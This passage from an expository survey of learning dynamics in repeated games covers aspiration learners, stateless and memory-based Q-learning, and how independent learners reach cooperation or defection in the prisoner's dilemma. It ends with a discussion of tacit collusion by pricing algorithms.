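Long-run payoffs can also depend on inertia, a tendency to stay with the latest action. The fictitious-play pair played a game that pays each player 1 only if their actions differ. If dissatisfied players always switch, two players who start with the same action in this game will both switch in every round and, like that pair, earn 0 forever. If each sometimes keeps the same action, one of them will eventually switch alone, and both will then earn 1 in every round. Izquierdo and colleagues note that the convergence theorems of Karandikar, Bendor and their co-authors assume inertia, so they do not apply to Macy and Flache's model, which has none. Players in that model still avoid switching together forever because they choose at random.

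The speed at which aspirations change also matters. In Bendor's models, aspirations stay fixed long enough for play to reach its long-run pattern. Under Karandikar and colleagues' rule, they change during play and must do so slowly. In Cho and Matsui's model, they respond strongly to each payoff at first, then steadily less.

### Exploitation and outcomes that are not equilibria

The most common objection to these results is that a satisficer does not notice when it could do better. Two players who cooperate forever have the highest external regret possible in the running game. Bendor and colleagues reply that the gain from defecting would not last, because the other player would react. This reply works only if the other player can react strongly. They concede that in large groups a single defection affects others less, and that restoring cooperation takes much more coordination. With a continuum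 of players, only Nash equilibria can last.

A player who never learns can also exploit one who does. Suppose a Bush-Mosteller learner with an aspiration of 2 faces an opponent who always defects. The learner receives either 0 or 1, both below its aspiration. If it learns slowly, its probability of cooperating settles around 1/(1 + √2) ≈ 0.41, so it averages about 0.59 and its opponent about 2.24. The learner could guarantee itself 1 by always defecting.

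Whether an opponent gains by exploiting a learner depends on the learning rate. Against a learner with l = 1/2, an opponent does better by using the same rule than by always defecting, since both soon earn 3 per round. With l = 1/16, two learners average only about 1.73 for more than two million rounds, and constant defection earns more during that time.

A player can exploit another who has a different aspiration, even if both follow the same kind of rule. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) compares players with fixed aspirations who, apart from rare mistakes, repeat their action after a satisfactory payoff and switch after an unsatisfactory one. Mutual cooperation emerges only if both aspirations lie between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If one player aspires to 2 and the other to 0.5 in the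 running game, the less ambitious player averages 2.6 and the more ambitious one 1. The less ambitious player keeps defecting because the mutual-defection payoff of 1 satisfies them, while the other keeps trying to cooperate.

Moving aspirations do not remove this inequality. Arieli and Babichenko's theorem guarantees efficiency, but in the running game it allows one player to average about 3.67 while the other gets 1. Bendor and colleagues likewise cannot rule out outcomes in which one player averages more than 3 and the other between 1 and 3.

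Noisy payoffs create a separate difficulty. Even if both players always cooperate, a player whose aspiration has reached 3 and who receives 3 plus or minus some noise will be dissatisfied in about half of all rounds. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) reports that research on aspiration learning had not yet dealt with noisy payoffs, although they are common in engineering applications.

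## Q-learning without memory of past play

A Q-learner keeps a separate estimate for each action and compares the estimates with one another, whereas an aspiration learner judges every payoff against a single standard. Computer scientists designed Q-learning for a single learner in an environment with fixed rules. Bloembergen and colleagues note that in this setting it finds the best behaviour if it tries everything often enough and its step size shrinks. This guarantee fails when two Q-learners play each other, just as it fails for other independent learners.

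The simplest version is stateless, meaning that the learner's choice does not depend on what happened in earlier rounds except through its estimates. After choosing action a and receiving payoff u, the learner changes its estimate Q(a) to

Q(a) + α × [u + δ × (largest current estimate) − Q(a)]

and leaves the other estimates alone. Here α is the step size, which computer scientists call the learning rate, and δ is a discount factor. The term with δ stands for the payoffs the learner expects in later rounds. With δ = 0.9, a constant payoff of 3 leads to an estimate of 30. With δ = 0, the estimate is a weighted average of the payoffs the action has earned, in which recent payoffs count most. In what follows, δ is 0 unless a value is given.

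A learner who always chose the action with the highest estimate might never find out that another action is better. Two rules for adding some randomness are in common use:

- Under logit choice, also called Boltzmann or softmax choice, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/τ). The temperature τ sets the amount of randomness.
- Under epsilon-greedy choice, the learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and picks an action at random with probability ε.

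Suppose a learner estimates cooperation at 2 and defection at 2.5. It cooperates with probability 0.27 under logit choice with τ = 0.5, and with probability 0.05 under epsilon-greedy choice with ε = 0.1. If its estimate of cooperation rises to 2.6, these probabilities rise to 0.55 and 0.95. The probability of cooperation changes gradually with the estimates under logit choice, but jumps under epsilon-greedy choice when the estimates cross.

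### Logit choice

Leslie studies a version in which the learner divides each step by the probability of the action it chose. Exponential learners who see only their own payoffs make the same correction. On average, all estimates then move at the same pace, and their mean-field equation is

dQᵢ/dt = uᵢ − Qᵢ,

where uᵢ is the expected payoff of action i against the opponent's current probabilities.

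Under logit choice, the logarithm of the probability pᵢ is Qᵢ/τ minus a term that all actions share. It therefore changes at the rate (uᵢ − Qᵢ)/τ minus the average of this expression over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. Replacing Qᵢ by τ ln pᵢ plus the shared term gives

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ × [(uᵢ − ū)/τ − (ln pᵢ − sum of pₖ ln pₖ over all k)].

The first part is the replicator dynamics, running at 1/τ times the usual speed. The second part raises the probabilities of rare actions and lowers those of common ones, which pushes the player towards choosing at random. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits Karl Tuyls and colleagues with first deriving the continuous-time limit of Q-learning with logit choice, in 2003.

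At an interior rest point, the two parts cancel for every action, so pᵢ is proportional to e^(uᵢ/τ). Each player's probabilities are then a logit response to the other's. Economists call this a logit quantal response equilibrium, and Leslie calls it a Nash distribution. It is usually not a Nash equilibrium, because players still choose worse actions some of the time.

In the running prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always earns 1 less than defecting. The logarithm of the odds of cooperating therefore moves towards −1/τ from any starting point, whatever the other player does. At τ = 0.5 the odds approach e⁻², so each player eventually cooperates with probability 0.12 and averages about 1.24. At τ = 0.1 the average is almost exactly 1, and at τ = 2 it is about 1.76. More randomness raises both payoffs because both players cooperate more often.

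Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, point out that learners who choose actions by their estimated values cannot generally play a Nash equilibrium. At a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player uses have the same value, so the player cannot tell from the estimates how often to play each one. In the variant of matching pennies that Kolumbus and Nisan gave to learning programs, two logit learners at τ = 0.5 rest at a point where the row player chooses Top with probability 0.68 and the column player chooses Left with probability 0.47, compared with 2/3 and 0.4 in equilibrium. The row player averages 0.30 instead of 0.20, and the column player still gets about 0.33.

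Leslie and Collins prove that the players' strategies converge with probability 1 to a Nash distribution in two-player zero-sum games and two-player partnership games. Matching pennies shows why the push towards randomness helps. Under the replicator dynamics, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes, so play circles for ever. With the extra term, the logarithm of this product rises at the rate

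(2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)) + (2y − 1) ln(y/(1 − y)),

which is positive everywhere except at the centre. Play spirals inwards, and both players average 0.

Leslie's proof for zero-sum games starts with estimates that match what each action would earn against some strategy of the opponent. Learners who start with such estimates behave exactly like players who give logit responses to beliefs about each other, and earlier work had shown that these players converge. All other estimates move towards the set of such estimates. Bloembergen and colleagues report proofs that the version with divided steps, known as frequency-adjusted Q-learning, converges in games with two players and two actions.

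In Leslie's simulations of Shapley's game, the learners never settle if both use the same step sizes, but they converge if one player's step sizes shrink faster than the other's. The faster learner then responds to an opponent whose strategy hardly changes. At the rest point, each player chooses all three actions equally often and gets 1/3 on average. Together they get 2/3, less than fictitious-play learners, who cycle in this game and get 1 between them in nearly every round.

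### How epsilon-greedy learners come to cooperate

With epsilon-greedy choice, the expected motion of the estimates changes abruptly when two of them cross, so the mean-field equation becomes a differential inclusion like the one for fictitious play. If two such learners with ε = 0.1 play the running game, with steps small enough for chance to average out, each takes the action with the higher estimate in 95% of rounds and the other action in 5%.

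| Both players prefer | Estimate of cooperation | Estimate of defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Moves towards 2.85, with 95% of the updates | Moves towards 3.85, with 5% of the updates |
| Defection | Moves towards 0.15, with 5% of the updates | Moves towards 1.15, with 95% of the updates |

Defection earns 1 more than cooperation in both rows. But the learner updates one estimate 19 times as often as the other, so it compares estimates from different periods.

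Suppose both players' estimates for the two actions are close to 2.85, with cooperation slightly higher. The estimate of cooperation stays there, while occasional experiments with defection earn 4 and slowly raise the estimate of defection until it exceeds that of cooperation. If one player switches first, the other starts to get 0 from cooperating and soon switches too. Both then get about 1, so their estimates of defection fall quickly. Their estimates of cooperation hardly change, because they seldom cooperate, and still reflect the payoffs from mutual cooperation. Cooperation soon looks better again, and both players return to it before either has learned how badly it does against a defector.

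With smaller steps, these episodes become shorter, and in the limit the two estimates stay equal. At a common estimate of 2.846, the estimate for defection rises relative to that for cooperation at a rate of 0.046 while both players prefer cooperation, and falls at a rate of 1.476 while both prefer defection. To keep the estimates equal, these changes must cancel, so the players prefer cooperation about 32 times as long as defection, or 97% of the time.

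The average payoff follows without a separate calculation. At a rest point the updates average zero, and each update is proportional to the payoff minus the common estimate, so the average payoff equals that estimate. For the running game it is

2 + √(1.5(1 − ε)² − 0.5).

| Exploration rate ε | Average payoff where the estimates stay equal | Average payoff if both prefer defection |
|---|---|---|
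| 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.85 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 2.68 | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 0.45 | No such state | 1.45 |

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, discovered this mechanism in a family of prisoner's dilemmas and named it spontaneous coupling. They prove that the cooperative state exists only if the exploration rate ε is low enough. If cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, their condition is equivalent to (1 − ε)² > c/b. The discount factor δ does not affect it. In the running game c/b is 1/3, so ε must be below about 0.42. In a game where cooperating costs 0.2 and gives the other player 1.8, learners can sustain cooperation up to an exploration rate of two thirds. Banchio and Mantegazza note that researchers usually set ε to 0.1 or less.

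Even with little exploration, the learners can end in mutual defection if their estimates start low. With ε = 0.1 in the running game, two players who both prefer defection will keep preferring it once all their estimates are below about 1.2. High starting estimates favour cooperation, and programmers often choose them so that the learner tries every action.

### Learners who start from different estimates

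Banchio and Mantegazza's proof requires both players to start with the same estimates. They find that without this symmetry the equation can behave chaotically, although play stays near the cooperative state and has similar time averages.

Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, had already studied the asymmetric case with exactly the payoffs of the running game. They describe a sequence of four phases:

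- Both players prefer cooperation, until experiments make defection look better to one of them.
- That player defects, and the other player's estimates fall until neither player has a clear favourite.
- Play alternates between mutual cooperation and defection by the first player alone, while the second player's estimates go on falling.
- The second player's estimates become so low that it prefers to defect whatever the first player does, which pulls down the first player's estimates.

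The players then usually return to mutual cooperation, and the sequence starts again without ever repeating exactly. If the last phase lasts long enough, though, both players can end up defecting permanently. In a simulation with ε = 0.1 that avoided this outcome, the two players' payoffs averaged about 2.75 and 2.45. Both get far more than the mutual-defection payoff of 1, but the chaotic motion can leave one player with more than the other even though the game is symmetric. Wunder and colleagues also find that the time spent in mutual cooperation is proportional to 1/ε, so cooperation becomes more common as exploration becomes rarer.

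### When exploration becomes very rare

The opposite conclusion holds if the step size stays fixed while exploration becomes rare. *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2021) uses stochastic stability to prove that epsilon-greedy learners then spend almost all their time in mutual defection.

For example, suppose the step size is 1/2, both players estimate cooperation at 3 and defection at 1, and both cooperate. One player experiments with defection, gets 4 and raises its estimate of defection to 2.5, which is still below 3. The other player's estimate of cooperation falls to 1.5 and then recovers. Much later, the same player experiments again. Its estimate of defection rises to 3.25, so it now prefers to defect. The other player gets 0 until its estimate of cooperation falls below 1, then defects too. After a few more rounds, both players estimate cooperation at 0.75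 and defection at about 1, and mutual defection continues.

Mutual defection ends only if both players try cooperating in the same round, as with the aspiration learners who made mistakes. With ε = 0.01, mutual defection therefore lasts about 40,000 rounds on average and mutual cooperation about 200, so each player's average payoff is about 1.02. With the same exploration rate and vanishing step sizes, the equation predicts 2.98.

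The two predictions differ because they come from different limits, as in the earlier examples of weak noise. The equation holds over a bounded period of clock time, in which low estimates of the value of cooperation rarely arise. Stochastic stability describes behaviour over unlimited time, in which even an unlikely series of experiments can occur.

Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak used this kind of analysis in 2007 for learners with a step size of 1, who remember only the latest payoff of each action. Dolgopolov extends it to every step size and also covers logit choice, under which cooperation can survive. A logit learner is less likely to try an action the further that action's estimated payoff is below the highest estimate, so some experiments are much rarer than others.

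In the running game, a player in the most durable form of mutual cooperation estimates cooperation at 3 and defection at 1, so it tries defection with probability of order e^(−2/τ). In the most durable form of mutual defection, both players estimate cooperation at 0 and defection at 1. To leave it, they must both try cooperation at once. Each does so with probability of order e^(−1/τ), so the joint probability is also of order e^(−2/τ). If the step size is at least 1/3, one joint trial is enough to restore cooperation, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stochastically stable. With a smaller step size, several joint trials are necessary, and only mutual defection is stochastically stable.

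The running game is on the borderline between cooperation and defection. If the payoff for mutual defection were 0.9 instead of 1, logit learners with a step size of 0.3 or more would cooperate almost all the time at low temperatures and average close to 3. If it were 1.1, they would defect. The payoff of 4 for defecting against a cooperator is not part of Dolgopolov's condition, although it affects whether grim-trigger players have reason to cooperate. One learner with a low enough step size can also rule out cooperation for both players, and Dolgopolov concludes that someone who wanted their program to collude would choose the highest possible step size.

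### How long defection takes to win

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, extend the result for epsilon-greedy learners to positive discount factors and to games with many actions. Their theorem covers the prisoner's dilemma, price competition in which the cheaper firm serves the whole market, and several auctions. In all of these games, the only stochastically stable state is one in which both players choose the Nash action. Simulations usually show higher prices because they stop too early.

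The waiting time grows very quickly with the discount factor. Suppose two learners with a step size of 0.1 cooperate in the running game, and only one of them experiments. With δ = 0, the experimenter's estimate of defection has to rise from 1 to above 3, which takes 11 experiments. With δ = 0.9, it has to rise from 10 to above 30, which takes 29. Even then, the players may return to cooperation, as they do in the cycles described above.

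Experiments with profitable actions break up cooperation, but experiments with bad actions can hinder this by restoring inflated estimates that earlier losses had corrected. A learner with a high discount factor δ adds most of its best estimate to the value of a bad action. If that estimate is 25 and δ is 0.9, an action with a payoff of 0 counts as 22.5. Xu and Zhao compare the learning process to a random walk that must reach the Nash state at one end. They find that the walk usually drifts away from that end when both players explore at random and δ is high. If at least one player avoids unprofitable experiments, the learners reach the Nash state in a manageable time.

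This also makes the effect of the step size hard to predict. In Xu and Zhao's price game with δ = 0.75, lowering the step size first slows convergence, then makes it much faster, then slows it again. In their view, the cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza describe are a symptom, because the players' estimates can move towards the Nash state while their actions keep cycling.

### Updating the action not taken

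Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the cooperation to the learner's estimates changing at different rates. They prove that a learner who updates all its estimates at the same rate learns to play a dominant strategy if it has one, provided the other players keep trying all their actions. One way to achieve this is synchronous updating, in which the learner also updates its estimate for each action it did not take, using the payoff that action would have earned.

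In the running game, the proof takes one step. Defection would have earned 1 more than cooperation in every round, whatever the other player did, so the estimated value of cooperation minus that of defection moves a fraction α of the way towards −1 each round. With a step size of 0.05, a learner that initially values cooperation 1 more than defection comes to prefer defection after 14 rounds. If ε = 0.1, the average payoff of two such learners falls from about 2.85 to 1.10. Dividing each step by the probability of the chosen action, as Leslie does, also makes both estimates update at the same average rate when steps are small, so it removes the cooperation without extra information.

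Xu and Zhao prove that with synchronous updating, the learners in their games reach the Nash outcome even without exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza analyse simulations of price competition by John Asker and colleagues, in which programs likewise charged competitive prices when they updated all their estimates and higher prices when they did not.

These results support the criticism that such cooperation is an artefact of the algorithm. Each learner misjudges what defecting would earn, and neither rewards or punishes the other. Each learner's external regret equals its share of cooperation, about 0.92 per round at ε = 0.1. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had warned that high prices alone might reflect a mistake by a poorly designed algorithm.

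But the mistake is profitable for both players, so their owners have little reason to correct it. If only one learner updates synchronously, it learns to defect and exploits the other for a while. The other then faces a steady defector, learns to defect too, and both average 1.10. Synchronous updating also requires information that a seller may lack, such as how many customers it would have had at another price. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore suggest that the designer of an online market should supply this feedback, so that the algorithms can calculate what their other choices would have earned.

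## Q-learning and gradient learning with memory of past play

Stateless Q-learners can cooperate for a long time, but neither of them ever punishes a defection, because their choices cannot depend on what the other player has just done. Punishment becomes possible once a learner keeps separate estimates for each recent history. A player's recall is the number of past rounds on which its action may depend. A Q-learner with recall 1 distinguishes four histories in the running prisoner's dilemma: both players cooperated, only the learner did, only the other player did, or neither did. For each history it has one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. If it takes action a after history s, receives u and so arrives at history s′, it changes Q(s, a) to

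Q(s, a) + α × [u + δ × (largest estimate after s′) − Q(s, a)].

The formula is that of stateless Q-learning with histories added, but the discount factor δ matters much more. Without memory, the term with δ is about the same whichever action the learner takes, whereas with memory, defecting leads to a different history from cooperating. If the other player punishes a defection, the estimates after that history are low, and the learner finds out that defecting now lowers its later payoffs.

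The problem grows quickly with recall. With recall ℓ there are 4^ℓ histories of full length, and a deterministic strategy picks one of two actions after each. That gives 16 strategies for recall 1, 65,536 for recall 2 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for recall 3.

### Which payoffs patient players can sustain

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the running game it is 1, which a player gets by defecting against a defector. A pair of payoffs is individually rational if neither player gets less than its minmax payoff. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient, remember everything and see each other's actions, every feasible pair that gives each player more than its minmax payoff is the payoff pair of some equilibrium of the repeated game.

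```
4 |.
  | ........#
  |  .......##########
3 |   ......###################
  |    .....####################
  |     ....#####################
2 |      ...######################
  |       ..#######################
  |        .########################
1 |         #########################
  |                  .................
  |                           .........
0 |                                    .
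  +-------------------------------------
   0        1        2        3        4
```

The horizontal axis shows the row player's average payoff and the vertical axis shows the column player's. Dots and hashes together make up the feasible set, and the hashes mark the payoff pairs that are also individually rational. The hashed region has corners at (1, 1), (11/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 11/3) and covers two thirds of the feasible set.

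Players with finite recall can come close to the same payoffs. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian proved a version of this in 2016, and *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) adapts it for learners. For any tolerance, if δ is close enough to 1, then for each payoff pair in the region there is an equilibrium with some finite recall length ℓ whose payoffs are within the tolerance of that pair. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect, meaning each strategy is a best response after every history, including histories that only a mistake could produce. It is also strict, so any departure lowers the player's payoff.

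In these equilibria, players follow a fixed path of play, punish any deviation for a few rounds, and then return to the path. Punishing for one more round is enough to make the equilibrium strict, and lengthens the recall by at most seven rounds in a two-player game. The recall players need depends on the target. To average 2.5 each by cooperating for three rounds and defecting every fourth, they must remember at least three rounds. With a memory of two rounds, they could not tell after two rounds of cooperation whether to cooperate again or defect.

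Askenazi-Golan and colleagues compute the minmax payoff with pure actions because Q-learners cannot in general learn the mixing that a mixed punishment requires. This excludes some games entirely, including matching pennies. There, a player who knows which face the opponent will show can always win 1, so the pure minmax payoff is 1 for both players. Their payoffs add up to 0, so no payoff pair gives both players their minmax payoff.

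### Strategies that remember one round

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) study two players with recall 1 who take turns learning, each finding its best strategy against the other's current one. With recall 1 there are only 16 deterministic strategies, so one can check them all by hand. For each strategy, Usui and Ueda assumed that both players use it, calculated the value of each action after each history, and checked whether the strategy always picks the action with the higher value. In general, only three strategies pass: always defecting, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift.

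A player who uses win-stay, lose-shift repeats its action after a payoff of 3 or 4 and switches after 0 or 1. An aspiration learner with a fixed aspiration of 2 does the same if it always switches when dissatisfied. The player therefore cooperates if both players chose the same action in the last round and defects otherwise.

Two such players have reason to keep cooperating if δ is above 1/2. A player that defects once gets 4 instead of 3. The players' actions then differ, so both defect in the next round and get 1 instead of 3, after which their actions match and both return to cooperation. The defection gains 1 now and loses 2 one round later, so it lowers the player's discounted payoff if 2δ > 1. The strategy must also be a best response after a mismatch. Defecting then yields 1 and restores cooperation in the next round, while cooperating yields 0 and delays the return by a round, so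 defecting is better at any δ.

| Both players use | Equilibrium if δ is above | Average payoff, starting with cooperation and without mistakes | Average payoff with very rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Any δ | 1 (they never cooperate) | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |

The two cooperative strategies differ in how they recover from mistakes. Grim trigger with recall 1 cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so one mistake leads to mutual defection until both players cooperate by mistake in the same round. With win-stay, lose-shift, a mistake lowers each player's total payoff by an average of 3 over two rounds. If each player makes one mistake in a thousand rounds, both average about 2.994 per round.

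Tit-for-tat fails Usui and Ueda's test because of what it prescribes after one player defects and the other cooperates. The defector will face a defection in the next round. If both players keep following tit-for-tat, they take turns defecting and average 2 per round. If the first defector instead cooperates from then on, it gets 0 once and 3 in every later round. The running game is a borderline case in which tit-for-tat ties with the alternatives at exactly δ = 1/3, but it is never strictly best.

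In *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Ueda (2021) found three further equilibria with recall 2. Ueda also proved that the shorter-recall equilibria remain equilibria when players can remember more, because a player gains nothing by using older rounds that the opponent ignores. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium however long the recall.

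### Learners who start near an equilibrium

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove two theorems about whether learners can keep playing such equilibria. The first is about Q-learners. For any payoff pair in the marked region, there is a strict finite-recall equilibrium with payoffs close to it. Let Q* be the table of estimates that is correct when both players follow this equilibrium. If both learners start with tables close enough to Q* and their steps are small enough, then their tables prescribe the equilibrium strategies in every round, with probability as close to 1 as desired. Their expected discounted payoffs, counted from the start of learning, are also close to the target pair.

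The main source of error in the table is experimentation by the other player, which gives the learner unrepresentative payoffs. In the proof, each player experiments in round t with probability c/t, and the step size at the nth update of an entry is c/n. If the constant c is small, two experiments are unlikely to fall within a large number L of consecutive visits to the same history. A single experiment then enters the estimate with a weight of at most 1/L, and the ordinary updates around it outweigh the error. Estimates for histories that never occur do not change, so they stay near Q*, where they began.

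The second theorem covers learners who adjust probabilities. Each player assigns a probability to every complete plan. With recall 1 in the running game, a plan fixes an action for the first round and one for each of the four histories, so there are 32 plans. The players play the repeated game over and over, and each time it ends after any given round with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.9 it lasts ten rounds on average. Then the players revise their probabilities. If plan a has probability πₐ and an expected payoff of Vₐ, its probability changes in proportion to

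πₐ^q × (Vₐ − average payoff of all plans, weighted by π^q),

and a correction turns the results back into valid probabilities. With q = 0 this is gradient ascent, with q = 1 it is a discrete form of the replicator dynamics, and with q = 2 it is a rule known as log-barrier dynamics. The players need not know the expected payoffs, since they can estimate them from the payoffs they receive.

Histories that never occur cause more trouble here. While both players cooperate in every round, their payoffs do not depend on what they would do after a defection, so they cannot learn that part of their plans from payoffs. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues therefore prove convergence to a set of strategies that all behave like the equilibrium after the histories that do occur. They show that near a strict equilibrium, moving towards it raises a player's payoff. The main difficulty is that a joint deviation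 could be profitable, but each player deviates with a small probability, so the probability that both deviate is the product of two small numbers and the effect is negligible. The theorem requires a starting point near the equilibrium, small and decreasing steps, and payoff estimates whose bias shrinks and whose noise does not grow too fast.

The results extend to some cases where players see only signals of each other's actions. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues give an example with win-stay, lose-shift in which a player occasionally receives a false signal that its cooperating partner defected. A player who remembered the whole game could sometimes work out that the signal was false, for example in the first round, and would ignore it. A player with recall 1 cannot, so it does best to react. Learners can therefore keep using strategies that fully rational players would abandon.

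### What the two theorems leave open

Starting "close enough" to the equilibrium can mean starting very close. For win-stay, lose-shift in the running game with δ = 0.9, the correct estimates lie between 25.2 and 30, and the smallest gap between the better and the worse action after any history is 0.8. The proof requires every starting estimate to be within a quarter of that gap, or 0.2, of its correct value. Estimates that close already favour the actions of win-stay, lose-shift, so the theorem covers how learners keep an equilibrium strategy but not how they acquire it.

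The required steps are also tiny. With the same numbers, L has to be at least 1,000, and the constant c has to be below about five millionths to guarantee a 95% probability of success. The chance that either player experiments even once in the first million rounds is then about one in 7,000. These conditions are sufficient and perhaps far from necessary, but when they hold, the players hardly learn. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that standard learning algorithms are "prone to discover" such equilibria, which is a stronger claim than their theorems support. They leave to future work how large the region is from which learners reach each equilibrium, and how fast they reach it.

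For Q-learners, a converged table does not guarantee that the players receive the equilibrium payoff, because they play one long game. The second kind of learner avoids this problem by starting each repeated game afresh. Suppose the Q-learners' tables prescribe grim trigger, a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium in the running game for δ above 1/3. The theorem applies, and the expected discounted payoff from the start is close to 3. But the experiment probabilities c/t have an infinite sum, so somebody will eventually defect, and from then on both tables prescribe defection. The probabilities that both players experiment in the same round have a small finite sum, so a return to cooperation is unlikely. The long-run average is then 1, although neither player's strategy has changed.

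With c as small as the theorem requires, the number of rounds before the first defection would typically have more than 20,000 digits. With c = 0.1, which the theorem does not cover, the first defection happens within a million rounds in more than 90% of runs. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the same experiments do no lasting harm, and the average payoff stays at 3.

### From mutual defection to cooperation

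Some Q-learners can reach cooperation from a start far away from it. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study learners with recall 1 in self-play, where both players use the same table of estimates. At first the table prescribes defection after every history. If some of the estimates for cooperating are optimistic enough, the learners pass through three stages:

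- They defect in every round, and their estimate of defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true value. When it drops below the estimate of cooperating, they try cooperation.
- They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so the two outcomes alternate. Bertrand and colleagues call this strategy lose-shift.
- The estimate of defecting after mutual cooperation falls in turn, because mutual defection always follows. Once it drops below the estimate of cooperating, the learners use win-stay, lose-shift and cooperate from then on.

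One natural way to obtain such a table is to train the learner first against an opponent who picks each action with equal probability. In the running game with δ = 0.9, the learner then values defecting at 25 and cooperating at 24 after every history. If two copies of this learner play each other with a step size of 0.1 and no exploration, starting from mutual defection, they defect for 7 rounds, alternate for 14, and cooperate from round 22 onwards. The table shows what happens if one of the estimates for cooperating starts lower and the others are unchanged.

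| Starting estimate of cooperating after mutual defection | Starting estimate of cooperating after mutual cooperation | Strategy learned | Long-run average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 |
| 24 | 15 | Lose-shift | 2 |
| 9 | 24 | Always defect | 1 |

Always defecting is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so learners who value cooperating at only 9 have no reason to try it. In the middle row, the value of defecting after mutual cooperation settles at about 19.5 and never falls to 15. The first row leads to cooperation without satisfying Bertrand and colleagues' formal conditions, so those conditions are stricter than necessary.

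They prove that learners that explore reach a cooperative strategy with high probability if their step size and exploration rate are small enough, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Their definition of a cooperative strategy includes lose-shift, which gives a payoff of 2 instead of 3 in the running game. They also ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of many combinations of step size and exploration rate, with δ = 0.6 and a game in which the gain from defecting is small. Cooperation was most common when both rates were low, and it never emerged at an exploration rate of 0.2. Deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table, gave similar results. The networks trained against a random opponent for 500 iterations and then against themselves, and settled on win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000.

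Self-play makes the proof possible, because players who share a table choose different actions only when one of them explores. Two firms with separate programs would have separate tables. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners keep changing strategy but use win-stay, lose-shift most of the time. Proving this would require finding the invariant distribution of the learning process, which is much harder with memory than in the stateless case.

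### When learning with memory does not settle

In zero-sum games, memory can make learning less stable. *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023) extends the replicator dynamics and gradient ascent to players with memory, and studies games like matching pennies in which players remember one round. In the only equilibrium, each player uses the same probabilities as without memory, whatever happened in the last round. Players without memory circle this equilibrium, but players with memory move away from it and approach cycles along the edge of the strategy space, staying longer and longer near each corner. Small differences in the starting point lead to quite different paths. In earlier examples where stays lengthened in this way, time averages never converged.

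Even if the strategies never settle, we can study the long-run record of play. A game with finite recall is a special case of a stochastic game, in which a state changes from round to round depending on the players' actions. Here, the states are the histories. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a form of regret for such games. At each visit to a state, it compares the player's current mixture with each fixed action, assuming that everyone then continues with their current strategies. Unlike external regret, it accounts for an action's effect on later rounds.

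When this regret vanishes, the long-run record of states and strategies approaches a set that D'Andrea and Light call Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibria. They prove that this happens under mild conditions for two standard kinds of learner. The first learns continuously in a single long game, and the proof requires that players who choose at random can get from any state to any other. The second uses a version of policy gradient learning, and the result holds in every finite stochastic game if its step sizes are suitable. Its regret shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of games played.

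Unlike the theorems of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, this result needs no favourable starting point, but it is less informative about payoffs. If δ is above 1/2 in the running game with recall 1, always defecting and win-stay, lose-shift both pass the test, as does a long-run record that mixes the two. Any average payoff from 1 to 3 therefore remains possible.

### Pricing programs

Much of the interest in these results comes from the legal question of whether pricing programs in markets can learn to collude without any agreement. Simulations published by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in 2020 did much to make this a serious concern. According to Bertrand and colleagues, ordinary Q-learning programs learned to keep prices high through reward and punishment, which competition lawyers generally treat as collusion.

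That finding depends on memory. Stateless programs keep prices high only because they misjudge what a price cut would earn, whereas a program whose rival retaliates does lose by cutting its price. If its strategy is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even a perfectly informed owner would keep it. A regulator could therefore not expect to lower such a program's price by supplying the missing feedback, as Banchio and Mantegazza propose for stateless programs.

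Bertrand and colleagues also report some evidence from a real market, a study by Stephanie Assad and others of petrol stations in Germany, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. Profit margins rose after stations adopted the tools, but only where several competitors did so. We would expect this if the programs had learned to respond to one another, though we cannot tell from margins alone which strategies they used.

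### Which equilibrium learning selects

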